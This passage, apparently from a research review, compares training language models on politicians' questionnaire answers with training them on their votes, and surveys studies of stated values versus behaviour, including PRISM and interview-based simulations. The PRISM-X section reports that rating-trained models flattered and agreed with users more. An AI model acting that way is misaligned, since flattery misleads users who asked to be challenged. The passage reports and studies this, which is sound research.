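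### Training on stated values

These studies measure gaps in existing models. For a developer with questionnaire data, it matters more whether training on stated values also changes how a model behaves in other tasks. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, using three open models of seven or eight billion parameters and 594 statements about ten basic human values, such as security, achievement and conformity.

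They first had each model rate the statements from 1 to 6. For each value, they then trained a separate version to rate that value's statements 1 while keeping its other ratings unchanged. On statements not in the training data, ratings for the chosen value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, so the models had learned more than the individual statements.

The researchers then gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4o had labelled each post with the value at stake and the verdict that someone with little regard for that value would give. A shift towards that verdict counts as positive and a shift towards the opposite verdict as negative, so moving ten percentage points from the opposite verdict to that one gives a score of 20. The training changed moral judgements as well as ratings, with average scores of 5.1 for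 Falcon3, 10.6 for Llama 3.1 and 18.5 for Qwen3.

It failed for conformity, where the ratings fell but the verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction in all three models. Nie and colleagues found that three quarters of the conformity statements used words such as "follow", "obey" and "respect", while statements about other values more often described active choices. When they rewrote the conformity statements in more active language, the verdicts moved in the expected direction. Rewriting statements about three other values in less active language weakened the effect. If political statements behave similarly, a trained model might reflect the views of a party that mostly defends existing rules less clearly than those of a party that mostly proposes new ones.

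Training on preference pairs made from the same statements had little effect on the verdicts, with average scores between −3.6 and 1.1. The test covered only one way of building such pairs, and it used DPO, not the ORPO method behind the Swiss model. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn to prefer certain statements without applying them elsewhere.

Judging a stranger's conflict differs from acting, so the researchers also used a text-based game that rewards players for reaching goals. Models trained to give less weight to achievement scored lower in all three cases. Training them to give less weight to power had mixed effects, possibly because the survey statements described legitimate influence, while the game measured harmful power-seeking.

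More recent evidence comes from first-person statements, which are closer in form to candidates' comments. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events. Each set of about 340 reactions expressed one belief about the self, such as being incapable or being capable, but almost never named it. On a questionnaire written by clinicians, the share of answers matching the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points in areas the training had not covered.

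Models trained on the "incapable" reactions chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often as those trained on the "capable" ones, on factual questions that both could answer correctly. Models trained to express worthlessness were less likely to state a need of their own. Training on the third pair of beliefs, about being lovable or unlovable, had no clear effect on behaviour.

The effect also depended on how the reactions were presented. In one model, the questionnaire shift was 22 points when they appeared as the model's own replies, 16.5 as another person's thoughts and 11 as examples on a worksheet. The Swiss model is prompted to answer as a member of the party, which is the form that spread most in this experiment. Training on candidates' comments might therefore change more than the model's answers about policy. But mixing in reactions from a second belief weakened the effect,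 so differences of opinion among a party's candidates might weaken it too. Wu and colleagues used artificial statements about the self, so their results cannot show how far the effects of political comments would spread.

Choices can also serve as training data. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning can give a model a specified attitude to financial risk. In *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025), training on data from participants in a behavioural experiment made a model's simulated beliefs and actions more consistent with each other. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) found that people conveyed their preferences to an AI agent better through choices than through written descriptions, partly because many had difficulty putting their preferences into words.

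## Surveys, interviews and ratings from the general public

Most data on people's differing values come from the general public, who answer surveys, give interviews or rate a chatbot's replies. Ordinary people don't vote in parliament, so researchers compare their statements with other choices, such as which reply they prefer or how they divide real money with a stranger. Researchers also find gaps here between what people say and do, some of which depend on how much respondents knew when they answered and how specific the question was.

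### Opinions on bills before Congress

Political scientists often test how well legislators represent voters by asking survey respondents whether they support a bill on which Congress has already voted, then comparing their answers with legislators' votes. Legislators usually appear more extreme than voters of their own party in these comparisons. Hill and Huber (2019), in *On the Meaning of Survey Reports of Roll-Call "Votes"*, doubted that the two choices are comparable, because legislators know far more about the bill.

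More than 9,000 Americans took part in three online experiments between 2014 and early 2018. Respondents read a short description of each bill and said whether they supported or opposed it "in principle". Some also read how the parties had voted, for example that 91 percent of Republicans and 31 percent of Democrats in the House had voted for a free trade agreement with South Korea.

This information moved most answers towards the votes of the respondent's own party. The table shows the average difference between Democrats and Republicans in their support for a bill:

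| Experiment | Respondents without party information | Respondents with party information | Members of Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, eight House votes | 26 points | 41 points | 56 points |
| 2016, twelve Senate votes | 28 points | 40 points | 62 points |

Adding one sentence halved the gap between respondents and legislators in 2014 and closed about a third of it in 2016. In the 2016 experiment, most Republican respondents took the Democratic side on four to seven of the twelve votes when the sentence was left out. When it was included, they most commonly did so on two or three, as most Republican senators did.

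Respondents may have followed their party, so Hill and Huber also tested the effect of less partisan information in the last experiment. Some respondents read a summary by the Congressional Budget Office, the non-partisan agency that estimates what bills cost. Average support for the five bills fell by about eight points, although the change was statistically significant for only two. Other respondents learned how the whole chamber had voted, which significantly changed answers on five of 11 bills.

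Hill and Huber also report that party information had less effect in policy areas where respondents felt confident of their own judgement, which would suggest that people use it to make up for missing knowledge. But the estimate is based on 22 data points and is not statistically significant, and party information also changed opinions on familiar subjects such as background checks for gun buyers. Party loyalty could therefore still explain part of the effect.

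The experiments show how a person's survey answer and vote can differ without the person being insincere. Someone might say in a survey that they support tax relief for small businesses. As a member of Congress, the same person would know that the bill adds about $77 billion to federal deficits over a decade, and might expect a better version later or want to withhold their vote to negotiate. The vote may also be procedural. Three of the twelve Senate votes, for example, were on whether to end debate.

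However, survey error is unlikely to explain all the disagreement between citizens and legislators. Matsusaka measured district opinion with referendum results instead of surveys and still found many votes against it. His overall rate of agreement is in the range of other studies of roll-call votes. Referendum votes also have weaknesses. Hill and Huber point out that many citizens abstain, rely on party cues or simply vote "no" on ballot measures.

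### General attitudes and single acts

Psychologists have found that general attitudes predict single acts weakly. Attitudes predict behaviour better when the question and the act are equally specific, or when researchers combine many acts.

Davidson and Jaccard (1979), in *Variables That Moderate the Attitude-Behavior Relation*, asked women about contraception and checked two years later whether they had used the pill. The women's attitude to birth control in general had a correlation of only 0.08 with use of the pill, while their attitude to using the pill during the next two years had a correlation of 0.57.

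Fishbein and Ajzen (1974) demonstrated the effect of combining acts in *Attitudes Towards Objects as Predictors of Single and Multiple Behavioral Criteria*. Students' attitudes to religion said little about most single religious acts, such as praying before meals, but had a correlation above 0.6 with a total over 100 acts. Simple arithmetic can produce such a difference. If every act has a correlation of $r$ with the attitude and of $c$ with every other act, the total over $n$ acts has this correlation with the attitude:

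$$R = \frac{r\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)c}}$$

With invented values of 0.15 for $r$, 0.05 for $c$ and 100 acts, $R$ is about 0.61. Each act depends partly on circumstances, such as who else is at the table, and these influences tend to cancel out over many acts.

In *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, a meta-analysis of 88 studies, Kraus (1995) found an average correlation of 0.38 between attitudes and behaviour. Eight of the studies varied how closely the question matched the act while keeping other conditions the same. In those, the correlation was 0.54 when the question was as specific as the act and 0.13 when it was more general.

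The studies of politicians use both stronger methods. The Swiss and Dutch researchers paired specific questions with votes on the same or similar proposals, while most of the American researchers combined hundreds of votes into a single score. Pairing one of smartvote's questions about general values with one vote would probably produce a much weaker result, even if every candidate answered honestly.

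### What people want from AI and how they rate it

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records both what people say they want from AI and how they judge actual replies. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, first wrote instructions for an ideal AI model in their own words. They then used sliders to rate how important qualities such as factual accuracy, safety, creativity and agreement with their own values were to them.

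Next, most participants held six conversations with AI models. Two were on any subject, two on something that reflected the participant's values and two on a controversial topic. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without knowing which model had written it. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model. Afterwards, participants rated that model's first reply on the qualities from the survey and said how much each quality had influenced their choice.

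How important participants said a quality was in the survey was only weakly related to either judgement. Kirk and colleagues suggest several reasons. People may find it hard to say in the abstract what they want, or may give the answer they think researchers expect. The models may all have failed to provide the quality, or the conversation may never have called for it. For example, someone who cares about safety but asks for a recipe has little reason to choose a reply for its safety. A participant might also enjoy provoking a model during a study without wanting such a model in daily life.

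Another reason is that participants' judgements after the conversations clustered near the top of the scale, and correlations tend to be weak when scores vary little. The comparison is also between two kinds of self-report, because participants themselves said what had influenced them. A more direct test would have independent judges score the replies for safety, then check whether people who call safety important give safer replies higher ratings.

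*Beyond Preferences* (2026) compares the general statements in PRISM with the reasons that annotators in another dataset, HelpSteer2, gave for preferring particular replies. Words related to tone appeared in 25.5 percent of the PRISM statements and 3.6 percent of the HelpSteer2 reasons. The figures were 11.5 and 0.7 percent for fairness, and 10.7 and 2.5 percent for safety. Only directness was more common in the HelpSteer2 reasons, at 14.2 percent compared with 8.3 percent in PRISM. The contrast shows that a developer who asks for principles will collect different themes from one who asks for reasons. It cannot show that anyone ignored their own principles, because the two datasets come from different people doing different tasks.

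### The same participants two years later

In September 2025, 530 PRISM participants returned for a second experiment, which Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *PRISM-X*. The share who used AI daily had risen from 5 to 32 percent, but their stated preferences had hardly changed. When participants saw the instructions they had written in 2023, 92 percent agreed that these still reflected what they wanted. Changes of mind are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the weak link between statements and choices in the first study.

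Participants then compared replies from four models without knowing which was which. All four were versions of Llama, although some of the profile prompts used a larger one:

| Model | Chosen as the best first reply |
|---|---|
| Trained on all participants' ratings and adapted to the individual | 31.8% |
| Trained on all participants' ratings, the same for everyone | 28.5% |
| Original model | 22.0% |
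| Original model with a profile of the participant in its prompt | 17.7% |

Training on ratings worked better than giving the model a profile of the person. But the result doesn't cleanly compare choices with statements, because some profiles contained only demographic facts and the others also summarised the participant's earlier ratings. The models with profiles wrote the shortest replies, and each additional 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being chosen by 1.57. Once the researchers adjusted for length, the models with profiles no longer had a clear disadvantage in participants' choices and rankings, while the individually adapted model still had an advantage over the original.

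Training on ratings from a diverse group improved the model for most people, but adapting it to each person added little. One possible reason is that people mostly agree on what makes a reply good, even when they disagree about politics.

Training on ratings can also produce behavior that people did not ask for. The trained models flattered users and agreed with them more than the other models did, and participants rated such replies higher. Yet some people in the original study had asked for an AI that challenged their views. A choice is not always better evidence of someone's values than a statement, especially when the choice takes a few seconds and the consequences appear later.

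Different measures of a participant's preferences also gave different results. The model a participant rated highest was the one they would pay most for in 72 percent of cases. But ratings, rankings and payments matched behavioural signals, such as which model the participant wrote to first and how much they wrote, in only about 30 to 39 percent of cases. With four models, two unrelated measures would match about 25 percent of the time. A person may write more to a model because its answer was wrong. Wu and Bodhwani similarly warn that engagement is not necessarily endorsement. They add that people can only choose among the replies they see, so a dataset can include many kinds of people and still contain a narrow range of opinions.

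On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the acceptability of systems that learn from their explicit preferences and ratings at 74 on average, compared with 53 for systems that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or demographics.

### Simulating people from interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model could answer as a particular person would. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, covering their life stories and views on society. Participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

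In the latest version, from November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's survey answers and choices in games from different information about them. A survey prediction counted as correct only if it matched the person's answer exactly. For the games, the researchers converted each choice to a number between 0 and 1 and calculated the average error. In one game, participants divided $5 between themselves and a stranger. If the model predicted that a person would give away $2.50 and the person gave $1, the error was $1.50 out of $5, or 0.3.

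| Information about the person | Correct survey answers | Average error in the games |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

The last row is a benchmark, because a simulation can hardly be expected to match people better than they match themselves. Dividing the best survey result by that benchmark gives a normalised accuracy of about 0.92. Interviews and surveys together closed about 65 percent of the gap between the demographic prediction and the person's own consistency. In the games, the same information did not improve the predictions. None of these simulations did clearly better than predicting the average choice for everyone, which has an error of 0.28.

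Park and colleagues trace the failure to what they call hyper-rationality, a tendency to choose whatever earns the most money. In one game, two players earn $6 each if both cooperate and $4 each if both refuse. If only one refuses, that player earns $8 and the other earns $2. Refusing pays more whatever the other player does, but real people often cooperate. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's self-image and values without showing how these affect behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.

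The result is weaker evidence of a general gap between what people say and what they do than it first appears. The five games cover only a few single acts, which psychological research suggests a broad interview would predict poorly. The games also left less room for improvement, since the error could fall only from 0.28 for the average choice to 0.21 for people's own repeated choices. The survey test was easier in one respect, because survey answers helped predict other survey answers.

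Fine-tuning an open model on other participants' interviews, survey answers and game choices did not solve the problem either. The model predicted 75.2 percent of survey answers correctly. It also reduced the error in the games to 0.24, but it did this by giving nearly everyone the same answer. A developer who looked only at the average error would not notice that the differences between people had disappeared.

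### Other tests of simulated individuals

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report much less success. They built "digital twins" by giving models people's answers to more than 500 questions, then tested the twins in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. Many of the outcomes were stated attitudes or intentions rather than observed acts, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share articles on social media.

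They measured accuracy as one minus the average error divided by the length of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. They also calculated how closely the differences between twins matched the differences between people:

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
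| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

An accuracy of 75 percent is only 12 points above the 63 percent that random answers reach, and predictions from demographics alone are practically as accurate. The correlation was low, and it is the more useful measure for anyone who wants to represent different viewpoints.

Peng and colleagues point out that the high correlations in Park's study come from a different calculation, across questions for each person rather than across people for each question. Suppose everyone rates honesty as very important and wealth as less important. A simulation that gives these two answers for everybody has a perfect correlation across the questions but contains no information about how people differ. The overall correlations in the American candidate surveys can mislead in a similar way.

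The newer version of Park and colleagues' study suggests that better models and richer information make simulations of people more accurate, at least for survey answers. A simulation based on demographics matched a simulation with no personal information 75 percent of the time, but matched the actual person only 61 percent of the time. A simulation based on interviews and survey answers matched the one with no personal information 64 percent of the time and the person 73 percent.

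In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could simulate people choosing between AI models. They gave it each participant's demographic details, their instructions for an ideal AI and a description of their values. When GPT-4o also read the participant's real conversations, it identified their favourite model 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. When the simulated participants held their own conversations, accuracy fell to 32 percent. The real participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69 percent of the time. The simulated participants preferred generic policy debates such as universal basic income, while real people also raised abortion, immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. A dataset of simulated users could therefore omit the disputes where pluralistic alignment matters most.

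Models trained on behaviour may be better at predicting it. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes Centaur, a model trained on people's choices in psychological experiments, as able to predict new participants' choices and generalise to new tasks. Park and colleagues propose supplementing interviews with observed behaviour, such as a record of someone's everyday computer use, collected with their consent.

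### How politicians differ from other respondents

Politicians' statements are public, while PRISM identifies participants only by a code. Candidates have a reason to stick to their public answers, but also a reason to answer strategically. Survey respondents may try to please the researchers, but they aren't running for office, so their answers are probably less strategic, though also less binding.

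Politicians usually know more about the proposals as well. Hill and Huber note that legislators devote time and staff to understanding a bill and predicting how the public will react to their vote. First-time candidates are more like ordinary respondents in this respect, which may be partly why American newcomers' survey answers matched their votes less reliably than sitting members' answers did.

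Finally, anyone can compare a politician's statements with later roll-call votes, but researchers who study the public usually have to create the choice themselves, with a few dollars or a better chatbot reply at stake. No one knows whether a PRISM participant who praises honesty is honest at work. The Swiss congruence rate of about 85 percent is therefore weak evidence of how reliably ordinary people act on their stated values. It comes from politicians who answered specific questions in public and then voted on the same proposals, mostly alongside colleagues who shared their views.

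## What statements and votes would each teach a model

No published study appears to have trained one language model on politicians' answers and another on the same politicians' votes. The calculations and invented examples below are therefore inferences about what each source would teach, based on congruence rates and other findings about real politicians. Published results carry the researchers' names.

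### One preference pair checked against votes

Suppose that Stammbach and colleagues' training program draws a preferred comment from a Christian Democrat who supports a proposal and a rejected comment from a Social Democrat who opposes it. Both candidates win seats, and parliament later votes on the proposal. Fivaz and colleagues found that votes agreed with earlier answers 75.8 percent of the time among Christian Democrats and 93.4 percent among Social Democrats. If each member keeps or abandons a position independently of the other, the probabilities multiply:

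$$P(\text{both keep their positions}) = 0.758 \times 0.934 \approx 0.708$$

$$P(\text{exactly one switches}) = 0.242 \times 0.934 + 0.758 \times 0.066 \approx 0.276$$

$$P(\text{both switch}) = 0.242 \times 0.066 \approx 0.016$$

If exactly one member switches, the two vote the same way, and the pair has taught the model a difference that the votes do not contain. If both switch, the preferred comment for the Christian Democrat describes how the Social Democrat voted. The same calculation for other pairs gives:

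| Parties of the two candidates | Votes still opposed | Votes the same | Votes reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Social Democrat | 87.5% | 12.1% | 0.4% |
| People's Party and Social Democrat | 80.9% | 18.2% | 0.9% |
| Christian Democrat and Social Democrat | 70.8% | 27.6% | 1.6% |
| Christian Democrat and FDP | 60.9% | 34.4% | 4.8% |

Pairs between the two centre parties do worst, since the stated contrast disappears or reverses in almost two out of five cases.

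The program does not check whether the two candidates disagree. When a Christian Democrat and a Social Democrat state the same position, a model learns no policy difference from the pair, but the two members would still vote differently in about 28 percent of cases. Comments can therefore hide differences in votes as well as exaggerate them.

### Errors that follow the party group

The table assumes that each member switches at random, independently of the others. But members mostly switch when their party group votes against their answer. In the 2009 data of Schwarz and colleagues, about two thirds of members in that situation switched. We also assume that 5 percent switch when the group agrees with them.

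Suppose a Green supports a proposal, a Social Democrat opposes it, and both party groups vote against it. The Green disagrees with the group and has only a one in three chance of keeping the position. The chance that the two members still vote in opposite ways is 0.95 × 1/3, or 32 percent, far below the 88 percent in the table. If each group instead shares its member's position, the chance is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90 percent. A developer cannot tell from the average congruence rates which of these situations a pair is in.

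The direction of the switches also matters. In an invented centre party with 30 members, 20 answer "yes" to a question and 10 answer "no", and the group then votes "yes". Two thirds of the opponents and 5 percent of the supporters switch, so almost eight members vote against their answers. The next table compares this with a party in which the same number switch at random:

| | "Yes" | "No" | Chance that two members disagree |
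|---|---|---|---|
| Answers before the election | 20 | 10 | 46% |
| Votes if members switch towards the group | 26 | 4 | 24% |
| Votes if members switch at random | 17 | 13 | 51% |

Random switching and switching towards the group both produce a congruence rate of about 74 percent, close to the Christian Democrats' real rate. But the first makes the party look more divided, and the second makes it look almost united.

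Random errors matter less as a dataset grows, because they partly cancel out and the more common position remains clear, but systematic errors do not shrink with more data. If the developer collected ten times as many comments from this party, the model would learn the two-to-one split more precisely and would still be just as wrong about the votes.

Comments therefore make a party look more divided than it is when it acts. Votes probably hide some disagreement among its members, because some of the 26 "yes" votes come from people who had argued for "no". Even the comments may understate private disagreement, since some Swiss parties give their candidates guidelines for answering.

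Both problems are likely to be worst for centre parties, where answers and votes differ most. Centre parties also build many of the compromises in the Swiss parliament, so their groups may change position as a whole more often than others. When that happens, even the most common comment among a party's candidates would not match how the group voted. A model trained on comments could then make a centre party look more independent of its allies than it is in parliament, while a model trained on votes could make it look less independent.

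### Naming a party or a person in the prompt

The Swiss model's prompt names only a party, which hides part of the problem. In the invented party, a model that always gives the most common answer, "yes", agrees with 26 of the 30 votes. A set of models that perfectly reproduced each member's own answer would agree with only 22. The party model does better because most of the members who switch vote "yes". But it leaves out the ten members who gave a different answer, whom a developer interested in pluralistic alignment would want to keep.

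Results from the European Parliament support the same conclusion. For the centre-left and liberal groups, Kreutner and colleagues' best model usually predicted the group's position correctly, and they conclude that most of the remaining errors concerned members who voted against their group. The simulated members voted against their groups about as often as real members do, so a model can produce a realistic amount of dissent and still attribute it to the wrong people.

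A developer who wants individual views could add more personal details to the prompt. In early experiments with a different model and training method, Stammbach and colleagues tried this with attributes such as canton, age and gender. It did not work, but they plan to try again. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* trained a separate model for each candidate, but tested the models on the candidates' other answers, not on votes.

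### Candidates who never sat in parliament

Congruence rates cover only people who won seats, but most of the comments in the Swiss training data come from candidates who never did. Nobody has been able to test how consistently those candidates' votes would have matched their stated positions.

Losing candidates might have been less consistent than the winners. A congruence rate of 85 percent fits a parliament in which about 16 percent of members' answers conflict with their group's later vote. If 30 percent of the losing candidates' answers had conflicted with their group's vote, and they had reacted to their groups as the winners did, their rate would have been about 77 percent. But losing candidates could also have looked more consistent than the winners, because candidates with little hope of winning may care less about standing out and copy their party's recommended answers.

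A member who leaves the National Council during the term is normally replaced by the next candidate on the same list, so researchers could run a partial test by comparing these replacements with members who won seats directly. Fivaz and colleagues do not report a separate rate for these replacements, and the test would not cover candidates far down the list.

The developer also has to decide how much a losing candidate's comment should count. In the Swiss training data, a comment by a student in a hopeless position on the list counts as much as one by the party's president. Equal weighting is defensible if the model is supposed to reflect everyone who runs for the party, but less so if users will take its output as a guide to what the party does in parliament.

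### Statements as the target

The argument for training on statements starts from the idea that voters choose candidates for what they promise. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge calls this promissory representation, one of four forms that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) says voting advice applications have strengthened promissory representation, because people now read candidates' profiles as election promises.

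On this view, a model should report what a party told voters, especially if the party later voted differently, because voters judge the vote against the promise. If a developer replaced the promise with the vote in the training data, users could no longer learn from the model that the party had broken its word.

The main objection to using stated positions is that candidates can choose answers to attract voters. Berdoz and colleagues used smartvote data from 2019 and 2023 to search for the answers that would get a candidate recommended most often. Their program repeatedly changed an invented candidate's answers and measured how often smartvote would recommend that candidate. In almost every canton, the final version was among the top recommendations for more than half of the voters. In Zurich, it gave an answer at either end of the scale to only two of the 75 questions.

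A party could get a similar effect by having its candidates change every "yes" to "rather yes" and every "no" to "rather no". Under the formula smartvote used at the time, this would have increased the party's appearances in the top recommendations by an average of 207 percent if no other party did the same. Under the city-block formula that smartvote has since adopted, the increase would be 46 percent. The incentive is smaller now but still considerable, although the experiment does not show that any party has acted on it.

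Statements can teach a model what politicians have promised, even when those promises were calculated. They are less suitable for training a model meant to express sincere beliefs, because a politician may not believe in a calculated promise.

### Votes as the target

Votes look more attractive under a different view of representation. A trustee is a representative who follows their own judgement of what is best, as Edmund Burke recommended, while a delegate follows the constituents' expressed preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the two roles as placing contradictory demands on representatives. Neither role is quite the same as keeping promises, since a candidate can promise something that most constituents oppose.

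If members are trustees, a vote that differs from an earlier answer may mean they did their job properly by hearing the debate, reading the cost estimates and reaching a better-informed view. The vote would then be a better training example than the earlier answer.

An experiment outside politics supports learning from what people do. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, 267 Americans chose between pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. An agent that saw 13 of a person's earlier choices predicted 74 percent of that person's later choices, compared with 71 percent for an agent that saw the instructions. An agent that saw only two earlier choices predicted as well as the one that saw the instructions.

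The advantage was small and varied from person to person. About half of the participants conveyed their preferences better through choices, a quarter through instructions, and the rest equally well through either. When an AI wrote the instructions, they were about as useful as the choices, which suggests that many participants had trouble describing what they wanted. Politicians have more practice at explaining their positions. They also vote as members of a group, while the participants chose lotteries only for themselves.

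Party pressure weakens the trustee argument, because a member who gives in to it is not following their own judgement. Mansbridge's "gyroscopic" representatives, who act on principles and interests drawn from their own experience, might be easier to understand from general statements of values than from a few votes.

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin recommends judging representatives by the reasons they give when they go against their constituents' preferences. Similarly, when a member votes against their own questionnaire answer, their public explanation may be more informative than the answer or the vote alone, because it can show whether they changed their mind or compromised.

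### Neither statements nor votes as the target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that preferences of either kind should be the target for broadly capable AI systems. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, which a ranking of options does not capture. They also criticise the way many AI methods infer preferences from choices. These methods often assume that people choose the better option most of the time and otherwise make random mistakes. With two options, the usual formula becomes:

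$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(U_{\text{yes}} - U_{\text{no}})}}$$

Here $U$ is the value a person attaches to each option, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the one they value more. If $\beta$ is 1 and "yes" is worth one unit more than "no", the person chooses "yes" 73 percent of the time. If the difference is four units, this rises to 98 percent. Mistakes in this formula are random slips, which become rare when someone cares a great deal.

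A member who strongly favours a lower voting age but always votes with a group that opposes it does not fit this pattern. A program that applied the formula to the votes would conclude that the member opposes the change. The developer could add loyalty to the group as another value, but then weak support with a little loyalty would explain the votes just as well as strong support with a lot of loyalty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result showing that even a program that prefers simpler explanations cannot use behaviour alone to rule out implausible ones, such as that people are trying to get what they want least.

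Their alternative is to align each AI system with standards that suit its social role and are negotiated by the people it affects. For a chatbot that explains party positions, parties and voters might agree that it must give a source and date for each position and must not present a compromise as a conviction. This example applies their idea to politics and is not their own proposal. The approach is attractive because nobody has to decide once and for all whether the statement or the vote is the party's "real" position.

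Such a chatbot still has to learn the positions from somewhere. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that matching preferences can be adequate for systems with a narrow task, such as planning a trip. The Swiss preference pairs arguably have a narrow purpose too, because they record only which of two comments fits a party's label. The criticism applies less to training on such pairs than to treating the result as a full account of the party's values.

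*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people's preferences change and partly form through interaction with AI systems, so aligning a system with a snapshot of those preferences can misrepresent people's longer-term commitments. A party model trained on answers from 2019 would be such a snapshot. If many voters and party members consulted it, it might also influence what they thought the party's view was.

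When a user asks what a party promised in 2023 or how it voted last spring, it is usually clear whether to use statements or votes. The choice is harder when the user asks what the party thinks about nuclear energy. Statements are the better starting point for such a question, because they exist for parties outside parliament and often include reasons. But for a party in government, an answer based only on statements would be seriously incomplete. In the Netherlands, governing parties' votes matched their stated positions only 51 percent of the time.

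### Keeping statements and votes apart

A developer who wants to use both sources could store them in separate fields. The following record is for an imaginary member of the centrist party group in the Swiss parliament:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Stated position | "Rather yes" to a voting age of 16, smartvote 2019 |
| Comment | The candidate's own words |
| Vote | "Yes" to dropping the bill, 12 June 2023 |
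| Meaning of the vote | Against having a committee draft a law |
| Closeness of the match | Same subject, different decision |
| Party group | 16 for dropping the bill, 13 against |
| Member's explanation | A public statement of reasons, if there is one |

The prompt also has to name the source. Suppose a developer turned votes into short statements, mixed them with the comments and kept the Swiss model's prompt. If a party had supported a proposal in the questionnaire and opposed it in parliament, some training pairs would favour the supportive text and others the opposing one. Let $q$ be the share that favour the supportive text, and $z$ the logarithm of the odds ratio in the ORPO loss. The average of the comparison term is then:

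$$-q\log\sigma(z) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-z)$$

This is smallest when $\sigma(z) = q$. If 90 percent of the pairs came from comments and 10 percent from votes, the comparison would push the model towards odds of nine to one in favour of the supportive text. The party's apparent position would depend on how many examples the developer collected from each source. With separate prompts for campaign answers and votes, the model could learn both positions without this conflict.

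Naming the source may not be enough if a model later receives both statements and votes in one prompt. *Should I State or Should I Show?* found that Claude was more likely than GPT to follow a person's written instructions when those conflicted with the person's past behaviour. Two chatbots given the same record could therefore answer differently unless the developer specifies whether to use the statements or the votes.

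*Align Voting Behavior with Public Statements for Legislator Representation Learning* (Mou, Wei and colleagues, 2021) describes a statistical model trained on about 1.2 million votes in the US Congress and on legislators' tweets. The researchers used hashtags as a sign of opinion, since supporters of a ban on an abortion procedure wrote about "life" and opponents about "choice". One part of the model predicted votes and another predicted hashtags, but both used the same numerical description of each legislator.

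The combined model outperformed earlier methods at predicting votes. Even when Mou and colleagues trained it on the voting task alone, it predicted 90.2 percent of votes correctly on bills from the same two-year Congress, compared with 77.5 percent for always predicting "yes". In a test on the following Congress, including new legislators lowered this version's accuracy only from 89.9 to 89.8 percent. The model also used each legislator's party and state, so this result does not show that it captured what was distinctive about each newcomer. When a legislator tweets one thing and votes for another, the model may place them somewhere in between, because it uses the same description of the legislator for both tasks.

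### Weighting answers by their strength

Another option is to give firm answers more weight in training, because they predict votes better. In the 2014 Swiss data, members voted in line with 92 percent of their firm answers and 66 percent of their weak ones. If two members give opposing firm answers and switch independently, both vote as they answered 85 percent of the time. For opposing weak answers, this falls to 44 percent, and the members vote the same way slightly more often than that.

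One reasonable way to weight an answer is by the logarithm of the odds that the member keeps the position. The odds are about 12 for a firm answer and 2 for a weak one, which gives weights of 2.5 and 0.7, so a firm answer would count almost four times as much. No published language model appears to use such weights for politicians' answers.

The weights would make sense only for predicting votes. A developer who used them to represent opinions would lose many qualified opinions and make parties look more extreme than their candidates are. Strategic answers are also a problem, because smartvote's formula rewards weak answers while the Dutch Christian Democrats' guide recommends strong ones. Developers should therefore not use the same weights for both countries.

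Berdoz and colleagues suggest two changes to voting advice applications that would affect this design. Allowing candidates to answer only "yes" or "no" would make manipulation harder, but it would also remove information about how strongly they hold each position. Showing how far each candidate's answers are from the party average would help voters notice unusual profiles. A developer could use the same distance to estimate which answers are most likely to change under group pressure. Berdoz and colleagues warn that the distance is only a rough sign of dishonesty, because some candidates sincerely disagree with their party.

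### Testing on later votes

Researchers regularly test models on votes not in the training data. Mou and colleagues did this, and so did *PAR* (2022), with a model that describes politicians through their social context and experts' knowledge of them. Nobody appears to have done it with a language model trained on questionnaire comments, although the Swiss data would allow it. A developer could train a model on comments up to 2023, ask it for each party's position on proposals from the following parliament, and compare its answers with the party groups' votes.

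The result would need to be compared with the party's majority answer to any matching question in the questionnaire, and with the congruence rate. If the model does no better than the majority answer, it has added nothing for that question. Even a model that reproduced every Christian Democrat's answer perfectly would contradict about a quarter of their votes, so a score of 76 percent for individual members might reflect the politicians' changes of position rather than a fault in the model.

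Such a test would not show how the model behaves in other tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that many of the preferences they found in AI models are emergent, meaning that training objectives do not easily explain them. A model could predict a party's votes accurately and still favour certain policies when it helps a user write a speech.

### Telling users when statements and votes differ

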